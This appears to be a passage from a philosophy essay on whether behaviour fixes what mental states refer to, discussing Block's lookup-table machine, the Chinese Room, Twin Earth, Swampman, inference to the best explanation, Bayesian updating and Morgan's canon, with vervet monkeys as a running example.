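Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that Quine's linguist overlooks how predicates combine. Suppose the speakers say yes to "White gavagai?" when they see a white rabbit and no when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts and "white" is true of white things, they should say yes both times, because the foot is a white rabbit part. Making "white" true of parts of white things doesn't help, because a toe on the white foot is also part of a white thing. So the linguist has to make "white" true of parts of white rabbits. Since the speakers also call huts and clouds white, she needs another clause for each, while the ordinary reading needs only one clause for all of them.

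This is good evidence against rabbit parts, for much the same reason that Bennett preferred one thought about predators to dozens of rules. It has less force against proxy functions. An interpreter who uses them needs only one rule for "white", that it is true of the proxy of anything white, and the proof guarantees that all combinations come out right. Evans could object that this interpreter has to find the rabbit before she can find its proxy, so the extra step explains nothing about the speakers. Quine agrees that exchanging bodies for proxies would be gratuitous, but he insists that we could do it.

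Lewis offers another reply, which appeals to the world's fundamental properties. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he held that some properties are more natural than others, and that natural properties are more eligible to be what we mean. For example, green is more natural than "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. Lewis allowed that adding is not perfectly natural, but said that quadding is "worse by a disjunction". On his view, if two interpretations fit Jones's behaviour equally well, the more natural one is correct.

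Van Fraassen (1997) says in *Putnam's Paradox* that this solution requires "anti-nominalism", the view that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that Jones knows what she means by "plus" without investigating what is natural. This objection seems less serious, because naturalness could help determine what she means without being her evidence for it.

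Even if Lewis is right about naturalness, naturalness doesn't rule out every permutation. In the charging machine example, shifting both points three metres along the line doesn't change the distance between them. The two interpretations use the same relation, so neither uses a more natural one. To prefer the machine's position to the point three metres ahead, we need to notice that moving the machine changes r, while nothing that happens at the point ahead affects r.

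Causal theories use this difference. On such a theory, "Asa" refers to Asa and not to Beth because Asa has the right causal connection to people's use of the name. Putnam replies that how "causes" gets its reference is as puzzling as how "cat" does. If we permute the things that "causes" is true of along with everything else, the sentence "reference depends on causes" will still be true.

The reply does not address the causal theorist's claim, which is that causal connections fix reference, not that the word "causes" or her theory about it does. An anchor holds a boat in place even if sailors disagree about what "anchor" means. If every account of reference first had to fix the reference of its own words, nobody could give one, and Putnam could not state which interpretations he was comparing.

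The causal theorist still has to say which causes matter. Putnam mentions the suggestion that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it, and points out that the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks. Causes also don't distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts, since a rabbit affects people's eyes through its parts. Evans's evidence and Lewis's naturalness are more useful for making that distinction, though causes do more to rule out permutations.

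Together, these constraints would exclude most of the strange interpretations. An observer who accepted them could use behaviour to find out what a state refers to, for instance by checking whether leopards or eagles trigger it. But the behaviour wouldn't show that the constraints are correct, because it fits the excluded interpretations just as well.

### Whether the indeterminacy does any harm

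Davidson accepted that several schemes of reference fit a speaker equally well, but in "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979) he argued that this doesn't matter. Like Egan, he compared the schemes to temperature scales. Two schemes can be different ways of recording the same facts about a speaker, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different ways of recording how warm a room is. Each sentence is true under the same conditions on both schemes, so the speaker has the same successes and makes the same mistakes on both.

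This is a good answer to the permutation proof if we care only about whole thoughts. The vervet's state can still be false when no leopard is near, whichever objects we assign to its parts. But accepting this answer means accepting that behaviour doesn't single out one relation of reference. The answer also doesn't help against Kripke's sceptic or Putnam's construction, because the rival interpretations there differ on what is true, as when Jones's answer of 125 is a mistake if she means quus.

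### The first person and experience

John Searle thought it obvious that the indeterminacy isn't real. In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), he argued that he knows in his own case that he means "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part". He concluded that if behaviourism implies there is no difference between the two meanings, then behaviourism is false. Quine agreed that the indeterminacy follows from behaviourism, but denied that it is absurd.

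Searle's argument has some force, because a reader has to grasp the difference between rabbits and rabbit parts to follow Quine's example. But a rival interpreter can reinterpret Searle's statement "I mean rabbits, not parts", just as they can reinterpret Karl's reports about himself. Even if Searle's self-knowledge is more than a readiness to say such things, it shows only that there is a fact about what he means. The linguist can't use that self-knowledge to learn what the speakers mean, and a vervet can't report any self-knowledge it has.

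Some philosophers think that conscious experience settles the questions about reference that behaviour leaves open. Terence Horgan and George Graham, for example, argue that thinking about a rabbit is a different conscious experience from thinking about a collection of rabbit parts, and that this difference makes the content of the thought determinate. If so, two agents could behave alike but think about different things because their experiences differ.

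Kripke considers the idea that meaning addition is an experience with its own quality, and compares it to a headache. Suppose Jones gets a distinctive headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. She couldn't work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5. A mental picture of a rabbit doesn't seem to settle reference either, since it is equally a picture of the rabbit's visible parts. Putnam's argument about sensations supports this, because in it a theory can predict every sensation correctly and still leave "cat" open to different interpretations.

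Horgan and Graham can reply that, unlike a headache or a picture, a thought has a conscious character that already includes what it is about. This avoids Kripke's comparison but assumes the aboutness that needed explaining. Putnam makes a similar complaint about Roderick Chisholm's view that the mind simply has a power to refer to outside things, which Putnam finds unhelpful and probably bad science. Kripke likewise calls it desperate to treat the state of meaning addition as primitive. Boghossian is more sympathetic to primitive facts about mental content, and points out that Kripke never shows what is wrong with them. If every attempt to explain reference in other terms fails, that is a reason to take such facts seriously, but accepting them gives an observer no new way to tell which agents have inner states that refer.

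### The same argument about ourselves

The permutation proof works for any set of names and predicates, whether a monkey, a machine or a person uses them. Quine applies it to his own language by imagining two rival manuals for translating between English and the unknown language. If we translate English into that language with one manual and back again with the other, we get a perverse translation of English into English that fits everything English speakers do. Kripke's sceptic also begins with an ordinary person who can add, and Putnam's ideal theory is one that human scientists would accept.

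These arguments can't by themselves show that some other agent's states fail to refer while ours succeed. Suppose someone says that a monkey's state isn't about leopards because the monkey's behaviour would fit a permuted interpretation just as well. The speaker's own behaviour, including their use of the word "leopard", would also fit a permuted interpretation. To deny reference to the monkey alone, a sceptic has to identify something that people have and the monkey lacks, such as a certain kind of causal contact, a history of learning, or conscious experience, and then argue that reference depends on it.

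## Whether two agents can behave alike and differ in reference

To find out whether reference depends on more than behaviour, philosophers have imagined pairs of agents that behave alike but differ in their inner organisation, surroundings or past. If only one of them refers to something, or if they refer to different things, behaviour alone doesn't determine reference.

A skilled pretender can't serve as the agent that behaves the same but doesn't refer. To show every sign of thinking about leopards, an actor has to work out what someone who had seen one would do, and he can hardly do that without thinking about leopards himself. Pain is different, because he can show every sign of it without feeling any. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block notices the same difficulty with intelligence. A system would seem to need intelligence to pretend perfectly to be intelligent, so he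 designed a machine that could do it without any.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, and not being cleverer than other people. His machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The programmers build it in the following way:

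1. They list every sentence that a questioner could type first.
2. They write one sensible reply to each. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. After each reply, they list everything that the questioner could type next, and again write one reply to each.
4. They continue until every branch of this tree has used up the hour.

In a conversation, the machine finds the branch that matches what the questioner has typed so far and prints the reply stored there.

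The tree grows quickly. If the questioner could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, the programmers would have to write 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. Block makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word English sentences. Three turns would then need about 10⁴⁵ replies, and six would need 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An hour's conversation, with 50 turns for the questioner, would need 10⁷⁵⁰. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the questioner type up to 500 characters at a time and calculates more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branching points.

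According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation, and the machine only found it. Block compares it to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Block's main reason for calling the machine unintelligent, though, is that it processes information in such an elementary way. He says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it.

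An unintelligent machine might still have states that refer. The sentences in the table refer to things because the programmers wrote them in English, but so do the sentences in a printed book. To see whether the machine has referring states of its own, suppose a questioner says his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. McDermott points out that an ordinary program would store the name in one place and use it whenever needed. The table instead has a separate set of branches for every name, with "Pradeep" in the replies in one set and "Michio" in another. The machine's position in the tree carries information about the man's name, but that position changes with every remark, and no lasting part of it combines with the rest to produce the replies. On an account like Shea's, which requires vehicles whose interactions explain what a system does, it is hard to find anything in the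 machine that stands for Pradeep.

Block extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. A creature's senses could have limited resolution, like a camera's, without making it less intelligent. Such a creature could receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a lifetime, so a large enough table could make a robot run from leopards whenever a person would.

No such table could exist in our universe, but that doesn't show that behaviour guarantees intelligence or reference. Block needs only a logically possible machine, because a claim about what intelligence consists in has to hold in every possible case. Another reply is that the machine does behave differently from a person, because it can't continue the conversation after the hour is over. Block answers that people also stop talking eventually, because they die. If we say that a person's capacity for conversation is unlimited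 apart from death, boredom and lack of memory, we are already describing the mechanisms inside the person.

Supplemented interpretationism can exclude the machine by adding a condition on what causes the behaviour. This keeps much of interpretationism, but it means accepting that behaviour isn't enough. The right condition is also hard to choose. Block considers requiring that the system not rely on a search that grows exponentially. But a computer that worked out someone's every response by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body might meet that requirement, and Block thinks it arguably wouldn't be thinking either.

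McDermott rejects Block's verdict on the table. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. If it runs for only an hour, it can reach only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could work out in advance what it would do after every possible input. This would produce Block's table without any programmers imagining conversations. McDermott concludes that if the original program had beliefs, we should grant them to the table too. This is a good reason not to dismiss the table merely because looking things up is easy. But a procedure can preserve all the answers without preserving the process that produced them, as when someone copies the results of Shea's digit-carrying machine into a table.

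Input-output functionalists accept that Block's machine has a mind. They hold that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do has the same mental properties as you, whatever happens in between. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version of the case in which a computer running an enormous set of spreadsheets replaces your brain and controls your body by radio. He argues that the resulting being would believe everything you believe. One of his arguments is that evolution selected brains for the behaviour they produce, and so favoured a particular inner wiring mainly for its effect on inputs and outputs. Since evolution also selected brains for their cognitive abilities, he identifies those abilities with the input-output properties.

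The premises could be true even if "believing" named a particular way of producing behaviour. Plants evolved photosynthesis because it provides them with sugar, but a plant that released sugar from a vast store wouldn't be photosynthesising. Pelczar acknowledges that his opponents can identify thinking with how the brain does its job as well as with the job itself. Still, his position is consistent, and Block's example will not persuade someone willing to say that the machine believes things.

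### Answers in Chinese

John Searle's Chinese Room, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), replaces the table with a person. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese merely by running a program, because running a program also only involves manipulating symbols by their shapes.

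The man can think and reason, so he is intelligent in Block's sense, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He could fail to understand it even if the characters he copies refer to things. Hilary Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" refers to elms because other English speakers can identify them. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, calls this the "division of linguistic labor". Similarly, the Chinese character for "elm" still refers to elms when the man in the room copies it. But he writes it because of his thoughts about its shape, not because of any thought about elms.

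Critics of Searle often reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Block takes a position between Searle and these critics. He imagines a robot with a tiny person inside who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing someone else's psychology. When somebody asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the tiny person works out which sound to produce, and the robot answers "Heraclitus". Block doubts that this robot thinks, but he holds that a system run by people following rules would be intelligent if the causal relations among its states mirrored those among ours. If he is right, we can't tell whether anything in Searle's room refers to elms until we know how the rule book works, for instance whether it makes the man update the same slip of paper whenever a question concerns elms. Searle's story still shows that a person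 who writes down good answers may not understand them.

### A different liquid

In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam keeps an agent's inner organisation the same and changes the surroundings. On Twin Earth, the liquid that fills the lakes and quenches thirst is a compound he calls XYZ, which differs from H₂O but is indistinguishable from it at normal temperatures and pressures. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry of these liquids. His double on Twin Earth is as similar to him as the different liquid allows. They say "water" on the same occasions and have the same feelings and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

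The argument depends on how people explain such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around her call "water". Scientists may take a long time to find out which samples are the same liquid. If a traveller had brought a jug of XYZ to Earth in 1750, Oscar would have called it "water", but on Putnam's view he would have been mistaken.

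One could say instead that in 1750 "water" applied to both liquids. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam can't support his verdict without assuming that natural kinds have essences, a doctrine he tried to avoid and that doesn't fit how scientists classify things. Putnam's argument is also harder to apply to animals. Suppose that vervets on Twin Earth flee from predators that look and hunt exactly like leopards but belong to an unrelated species. A vervet doesn't intend its alarm state to apply to whatever is the same species as the animal in front of it. A theory such as Millikan's might still distinguish the alarm states of vervets on the two planets, because different predators killed their ancestors, but that would be a different argument from Putnam's.

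Even if Putnam is right about Oscar, Oscar and his double behave alike only if we describe their bodily movements and leave out what they are dealing with. Oscar drinks and washes in H₂O, which his double has never touched. Behaviour, as used here, includes an agent's surroundings, so an interpreter watching the two men would have different facts to explain about each.

This reply has to count past behaviour too. Suppose Oscar wakes up on Twin Earth and drinks from a lake beside his double. Both are now drinking XYZ and calling it "water", but by Putnam's reasoning only Oscar is wrong, because of what he drank and talked about at home. Sometimes the reply also has to count other people's behaviour. Putnam imagines a double whose community uses "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. If neither Oscar nor this double has ever been near either tree, the relevant difference is in how the people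 around them use the words. An interpretationist can include all of this, but what a person refers to then depends on much more than that person's own responses.

Input-output functionalists can't give the same reply so easily. Oscar's brain and his double's have the same inputs and outputs, so on Pelczar's general definition the two men have the same mental properties. Anyone who accepts both that definition and Putnam's verdict has to say that a belief's reference depends partly on something other than the believer's mental properties.

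### A duplicate with no past

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson changes only the agent's history. He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into a physical replica of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson denies that the replica means anything by its sounds or has any thoughts. It can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and it didn't learn the word "house" in circumstances that could have given it a meaning.

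This is a surprising view for an interpretationist, since Swampman is as easy to interpret as Davidson, but a fully informed interpreter would know where Swampman came from. Davidson also allows that an agent created by accident could come to think. In a footnote, he says that Swampman needs time to acquire the right causal history. After a year in the house, his word "house" might mean what Davidson's did. He could therefore say "I'm going back to the house" on his first day and again a year later, with the same tone and result, but mean something by it only the second time.

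Many philosophers have the opposite intuition, that Swampman would have thoughts about houses from the start. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* tries to reconcile this intuition with theories that require a history, by making a structure's content depend on why the structure persists. If this is right, a structure that arose by chance might gain content once its usefulness helped explain why it persisted.

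Davidson and Swampman have different pasts, so someone who counts an agent's whole life as behaviour can deny that they behave alike. A better test would be a newly hatched chick about to peck at grain for the first time, and a chance duplicate of it. Neither has dealt with grain before, and we can suppose that they will behave identically from now on. On Millikan's theory, the ordinary chick has a state that is about food because of what pecking did for its ancestors, while the duplicate's state is about nothing. If she is right, even a complete record of behaviour doesn't guarantee reference. But people who think both states are about food will take the example as an objection to her theory, and describing the chicks in more detail won't settle who is right.

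### Thoughts that never show

Agents can also have mental states that their behaviour doesn't reveal. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Putnam imagines "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They mention their pain only in pleasant, even voices. After millions of years, their children are born with the same beliefs about hiding pain, so the babies don't cry. *Some objections to behaviorism* quotes a further version in which they don't admit to having pains. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family.

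Putnam compares pain to polio. When doctors discovered that a virus causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. The doctors had been using the word for whatever normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Putnam thinks pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and screaming, and a cause can occur without its usual effects. A vervet's thought about a leopard could also occur without its usual effects, as in the monkey too lame to climb.

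Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1995) describes "weather watchers", intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a great interest in the weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they are physically unable to act on them and aren't disposed to do anything. This makes them a harder case for behaviourists than super-spartans, because a behaviourist might say that super-spartans are still disposed to scream and are only holding themselves back. David Lewis's suggestion that a state can have the content it usually has in others of the same kind doesn't help the behaviourist, since no weather watcher ever behaves.

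Strawson holds that conscious experience is what distinguishes the mental, not behaviour. Someone who disagrees can ask what makes a weather watcher's state about clouds. That would be hard to explain on Shea's account unless the watchers perform some task. Buckner's account might explain it, because the watchers could learn from failed predictions. For example, a watcher that expected rain whenever the sky darkened might find that none fell, and come to expect rain only when the wind dropped as well. Its state could then be about something in the weather even though nobody else could see that it had learned anything.

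If creatures that refer without behaving are possible, reference doesn't consist in behaviour. That would count against Dennett's claim that being predictable in the right way is all there is to being a believer, but not against the weaker claim that the right behaviour, whenever it occurs, guarantees reference. Only cases like Block's machine and the duplicate chick could refute the weaker claim.

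### Rare cases and ordinary evidence

Someone who regards behaviour only as evidence can accept that all these cases are possible. The size of Block's table matters a great deal to how strong that evidence is, though not to whether behaviour guarantees reference. If no table in our universe could cover six turns of unrestricted conversation, sensible answers to a long series of unexpected questions are excellent evidence that the speaker isn't using one. Lightning is even less likely to assemble a duplicate of a philosopher or a chick.

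A program can fool people without storing every reply, though. Block describes one that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It searches for key words, so a sentence containing "father" might make it ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately, but people who set out to test the program usually exposed it quickly. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". A program with a few good tricks may produce the same friendly conversation as a person, so that conversation is weak evidence about what either is thinking. Probing is better evidence because it is more likely to make the two respond differently.

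Twin Earth is a problem for observers who record an agent's responses without finding out what it is responding to. Visitors from Earth could learn that "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth by analysing the liquid, but not by listening more carefully to how people use the word. A researcher may likewise mistake what an animal's state is about if two things look the same to the animal and the researcher doesn't know which one it has encountered.

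The super-spartans and weather watchers don't weaken the evidence from a monkey that responds to leopards in many suitable ways. They do give us reason to be cautious about what we infer when a monkey does nothing.

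## Whether the best explanation of behaviour should be believed

A monkey's appropriate responses to leopards are evidence of an inner state about leopards because such a state seems to explain them best. Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation, or abduction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry end their friendship in a terrible row, and someone later sees them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up, but this could be wrong, since they may be former business partners who still have money to discuss.

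Suppose a vervet takes refuge when it hears the ground-predator call, smells a leopard or sees a spotted flank in the grass. The argument that it has a state about leopards goes as follows:

1. The monkey takes refuge in all three situations.
2. A state that stands for leopards would explain why.
3. No other explanation that researchers have considered explains it as well.
4. An explanation that beats every other one considered is probably true.
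5. So the monkey probably has a state that stands for leopards.

Observation and comparison can support the first three premises. The fourth is doubtful, for several reasons.

### The true explanation may be missing

In 1989, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that we can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of, so the one we choose may be "the best of a bad lot". In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues add that the problem would remain even if the best of all possible explanations were usually true, because we would still need to assume that the true explanation is probably among the ones we compared.

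Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't guarantee this, as Dellsén shows in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. If someone comes home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and valuables missing, "there was a break-in" explains all of it. "There was no break-in" explains none of it and so loses the comparison, but the negation of any other story that fitted the scene would lose too. Similarly, "the monkey's state isn't about leopards" doesn't explain why the monkey climbs, whereas "its state is about large cats" might.

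Another response is to conclude only that the best explanation is more likely to be true than its listed rivals. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, reads Peter Lipton's influential account this way. One can also keep the stronger conclusion and require the best explanation to be good in its own right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has a criterion for "good enough". Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead allows the inference only once we have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which we usually have only late in an inquiry. That seems right for the monkey, because a researcher who knows what else vervets can detect and learn is much better placed to make the inference than one who has merely failed to think of an alternative.

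### The winner may be useful but false

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober draws on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data by measuring how well it fits the old data and subtracting a penalty for each number researchers had to estimate. By this standard, a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one.

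For example, suppose a monkey climbs after 50 per cent of one caller's alarms and 52 per cent of another's. A model with a single rate for both callers is false. But if researchers have only 20 trials with each caller, the false model predicts better, because chance affects one pooled estimate less than two separate ones. The expected squared error is about 0.0063 with a single rate and about 0.0125 with separate rates. Supposing that a monkey has one state about leopards could similarly improve predictions even if the monkey has no such state, because it replaces many small regularities with one.

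Bennett imagines discovering that an animal's brain contains thousands of mechanisms, each dealing with a different input and output, and that no single item is responsible for the overall pattern. Saying that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby could still be the best way to unify its behaviour. Bennett is sometimes strongly inclined to go on attributing the belief, and an interpretationist can agree with him. A realist about content would have to say that the explanation was useful, but that no state in the animal stood for a predator.

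### Rivals that predict the same behaviour

Researchers who study chimpanzees face what Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, calls the "logical problem". A chimpanzee that avoids food when a dominant animal is watching may be reasoning about what that animal can see, or it may have learned how others behave when they face food. Researchers can usually adjust each account to predict whatever the other predicts.

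Bennett compares two hypotheses about an animal. On the first, it has the concepts of one, two, three and equal number, but not four. On the second, it also has the concept of four, but something prevents it from using that concept except to compare groups of four with other groups. No behaviour could show which hypothesis is true. Bennett prefers the first unless a wider theory of the animal's thinking gives us a reason to posit both the extra concept and the obstacle to using it.

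Some rival explanations that look equivalent make different predictions once researchers record more than one response. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) compares a stimulus that causes two responses separately with one that causes both through a single inner state. Suppose an alarm call makes a monkey climb in half of all trials and look down in half. The monkey should do both in about a quarter of trials if the call causes each response independently, but in half if a single inner state occurs in half of the trials and always causes both. A result near a half would be good evidence for such a state, but it wouldn't show that the state is about leopards, because general alertness could produce the same pattern.

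### How much a test should change our minds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how strongly a test supports one hypothesis over another. In its odds form, it is

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result | first hypothesis) / P(result | second hypothesis).

Suppose researchers think the odds are 1 to 9 that a monkey's state represents the object rather than merely responding to a cue. They devise a test that the monkey would pass with probability 0.8 if the state represents the object and 0.2 if it merely responds to a cue. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so they become 4 to 9. The probability that the state represents the object rises from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, which makes the hypothesis much more likely than before but still probably false.

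After three passes, the odds are 4³ to 9, or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of about 88 per cent. This calculation requires the tests to be independent, meaning that on either hypothesis, passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. If all three tests contain the same overlooked cue, a monkey that uses it to pass the first will pass the others too, and the odds should stay near 4 to 9. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8, so failing the first test would leave them at 1 to 36.

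In the same example, leaving out a hypothesis can make an explanation seem more probable than it is. Suppose nobody considered that the state might represent danger on the ground, a hypothesis that was initially as likely as the leopard hypothesis and also gives a pass a probability of 0.8. After three passes, the odds between leopards, a cue and danger are 64 to 9 to 64. Leopards are still about 7 times as likely as a cue, but their probability is only 64/137, or about 47 per cent, so it was wrong to conclude that the state probably represents leopards.

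A thousand more tests of this kind would not help us decide whether the content is leopards or danger on the ground, because each pass multiplies their odds by 0.8/0.8 = 1. A different test might help, such as showing the monkey a dangerous animal that is nothing like a leopard. But if two contents predict every possible result equally well, as the permuted interpretations do, no result should change the odds we gave them at the start.

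Probability theory doesn't supply those initial odds. Lipton proposed setting them by asking which hypothesis would explain things better. Philosophers who prefer simpler explanations can then give the ordinary interpretation higher odds than a permuted one. This is justified only if simpler explanations are more likely to be true, which no experiment on the monkey can settle.

### Morgan's canon

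The best-known rule for choosing between explanations of animal behaviour comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. In 1894, he advised against attributing an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could account for it. His dog, for example, learned to open a gate after happening to lift the latch with its head, but someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches. Morgan later changed the rule's wording from "can be interpreted" to "can be fairly interpreted", as *Morgan's canon* (2019) records.

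Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, finds several versions of this rule in use. Some psychologists have taken it to forbid all talk of animals' thoughts. Others conclude that the lower explanation is true, at least for now, whenever it fits the data. Under a more modest version, researchers only have to avoid accepting the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one. If the data fit both explanations, researchers who follow the second version must believe the lower one, while those who follow the third can stay undecided.

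Sober asks what Morgan's rule could mean in terms of probability. It must mean that, before we observe a particular animal, it is more likely to have only the lower ability than to have both the lower and the higher. The rule can't mean only that the higher ability is no more likely than the lower. An animal that has thoughts about thoughts presumably also has thoughts about other things, so that would be true whatever evidence we found, and Morgan allowed evidence to justify a higher explanation. We could know that the rule is right only by learning something about animals, just as we would have to learn something about baskets to know that one is more likely to contain exactly one apple than exactly two.

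Defenders of the canon have offered evidence of this sort. Sara Shettleworth points out that simple forms of learning are widespread among animals, while more sophisticated processes are probably rare. Bennett accepts that the canon may be sound advice, but only because most minds on Earth are fairly simple. It would be bad advice on a planet where most creatures that seemed to pursue goals really were reasoning about them. If he is right, the canon summarises what we believe about animals here and has no independent authority.

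Fitzpatrick doubts that we know enough even about animals to judge how likely they are to have higher abilities. Researchers disagree about how much behaviour simple learning can explain, and about how rare some higher abilities are. He accepts that a fruit fly's tiny brain makes it unlikely to think about its own thoughts, but this is no reason to set low odds for every species. Clatterbuck and Sober, in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for His Canon* (2025), are more sympathetic to the canon. They trace it to Morgan's beliefs that higher faculties require lower ones and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If a lower faculty already produces some behaviour, that behaviour is no reason to think a higher one evolved. This is a better defence than an appeal to simplicity, but it depends on evolution having worked as Morgan supposed.

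Many people support the canon because they think humans are too quick to see minds like their own. But following it also makes us more likely to overlook such minds where they exist. Fitzpatrick suspects that Karl von Frisch might never have discovered the honeybee's dance language if he had accepted the lower explanation available when he began, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule that treats both mistakes alike, by which we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. This seems the better rule for deciding what to accept, although someone using Bayes' rule still has to judge how likely each explanation is before considering the evidence.

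### Simpler mechanisms and simpler evolution

People often defend Morgan's canon as an application of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Morgan thought that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often that the animal is like us, and he meant his canon to counteract this. His remark makes more sense if we distinguish explanations that posit a simpler mechanism in the animal from those that posit fewer changes in its evolution.

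Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, sets out the evolutionary version of the argument, which the primatologist Frans de Waal uses to argue that we should expect our relatives to resemble us. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees share a behaviour, that mental state M produces it in humans, and that a simpler mechanism A could also produce it. If their distant ancestors had neither M nor A, and chimpanzees share M with us, one evolutionary change is enough to explain the behaviour in both species. If chimpanzees have A instead, two changes are needed. Counting changes therefore favours attributing M to chimpanzees, even though A is simpler.

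The argument works only if both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants capture other ants and put them to work, but this is no reason to think they have the motives of human slave-owners, because the two practices evolved separately. The argument is also unconvincing if the two species are known to use different neural mechanisms. And it gives no reason to credit chimpanzees with thoughts about thoughts unless they do something that requires such thoughts.

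Even when these conditions hold, the conclusion is modest. In the 2018 paper, Sober says that the human case raises the probability that chimpanzees have the same trait, but he rejects de Waal's stronger claim that it makes the human-like hypothesis the more probable one. In the earlier example, a biologist who started with odds of 1 to 9 might move to something like 1 to 4. Shared ancestry also does little to settle what a state is about. If vervets and humans inherited the same way of recognising predators, the vervet's state could still be about either leopards or large cats in general.

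### Minds with no known relatives

People also reason from their own case. I know that I wince because I am in pain, so when I see someone else wince, I infer that they are in pain too. The standard objection is that this argument from analogy generalises from a single mind. Sober thinks sample size matters much less than whether the cases are connected.

He compares two urns full of coloured balls. Suppose each urn is filled from one of two sacks, one with 90 per cent green balls and the other with 10 per cent. If a single coin toss decides the sack for both urns, drawing one green ball from the first urn raises the chance of drawing green from the second from 50 to 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a separate toss decides the sack for each urn, the chance for the second stays at 50 per cent, however many green balls are drawn from the first.

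We share ancestors with other people and, more distantly, with vervets, but not with creatures that evolved independently on another planet. Sober therefore suspects that we can learn nothing from our own case about why such creatures behave as they do. He thinks the same is arguably true of computers, which people build to produce certain behaviour. But he mentions that students of the same teacher also tend to resemble each other. A connection through learning rather than ancestry could matter for systems trained on human text.

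An unrelated creature's behaviour can still be evidence about its mind, but people may start from very different odds. Biologists can base their odds for a vervet on what they know about monkeys and other mammals. It isn't clear which group an alien belongs in, and the odds might be quite different for "creatures that solve problems" and "things that don't share our ancestry". Suppose one observer starts at 1 to 1 and another at 1 to 999. After three passes with the numbers used above, the first is about 98 per cent confident that the alien's state represents the object, and the second only about 6 per cent. The second observer would reach roughly even odds after five passes.

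These observers will eventually agree if they accept the same probabilities of passing. But those probabilities are also harder to justify for an unfamiliar creature. Researchers rely on what they know about monkeys' senses and habits when they say that a monkey responding only to a cue would pass 20 per cent of the time. An alien might have senses that let it pass 80 per cent of the time by using a cue no human had noticed. Each pass would then leave the odds unchanged, and further tests of the same kind would not bring the observers any closer together.

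### The advice to ignore behaviour

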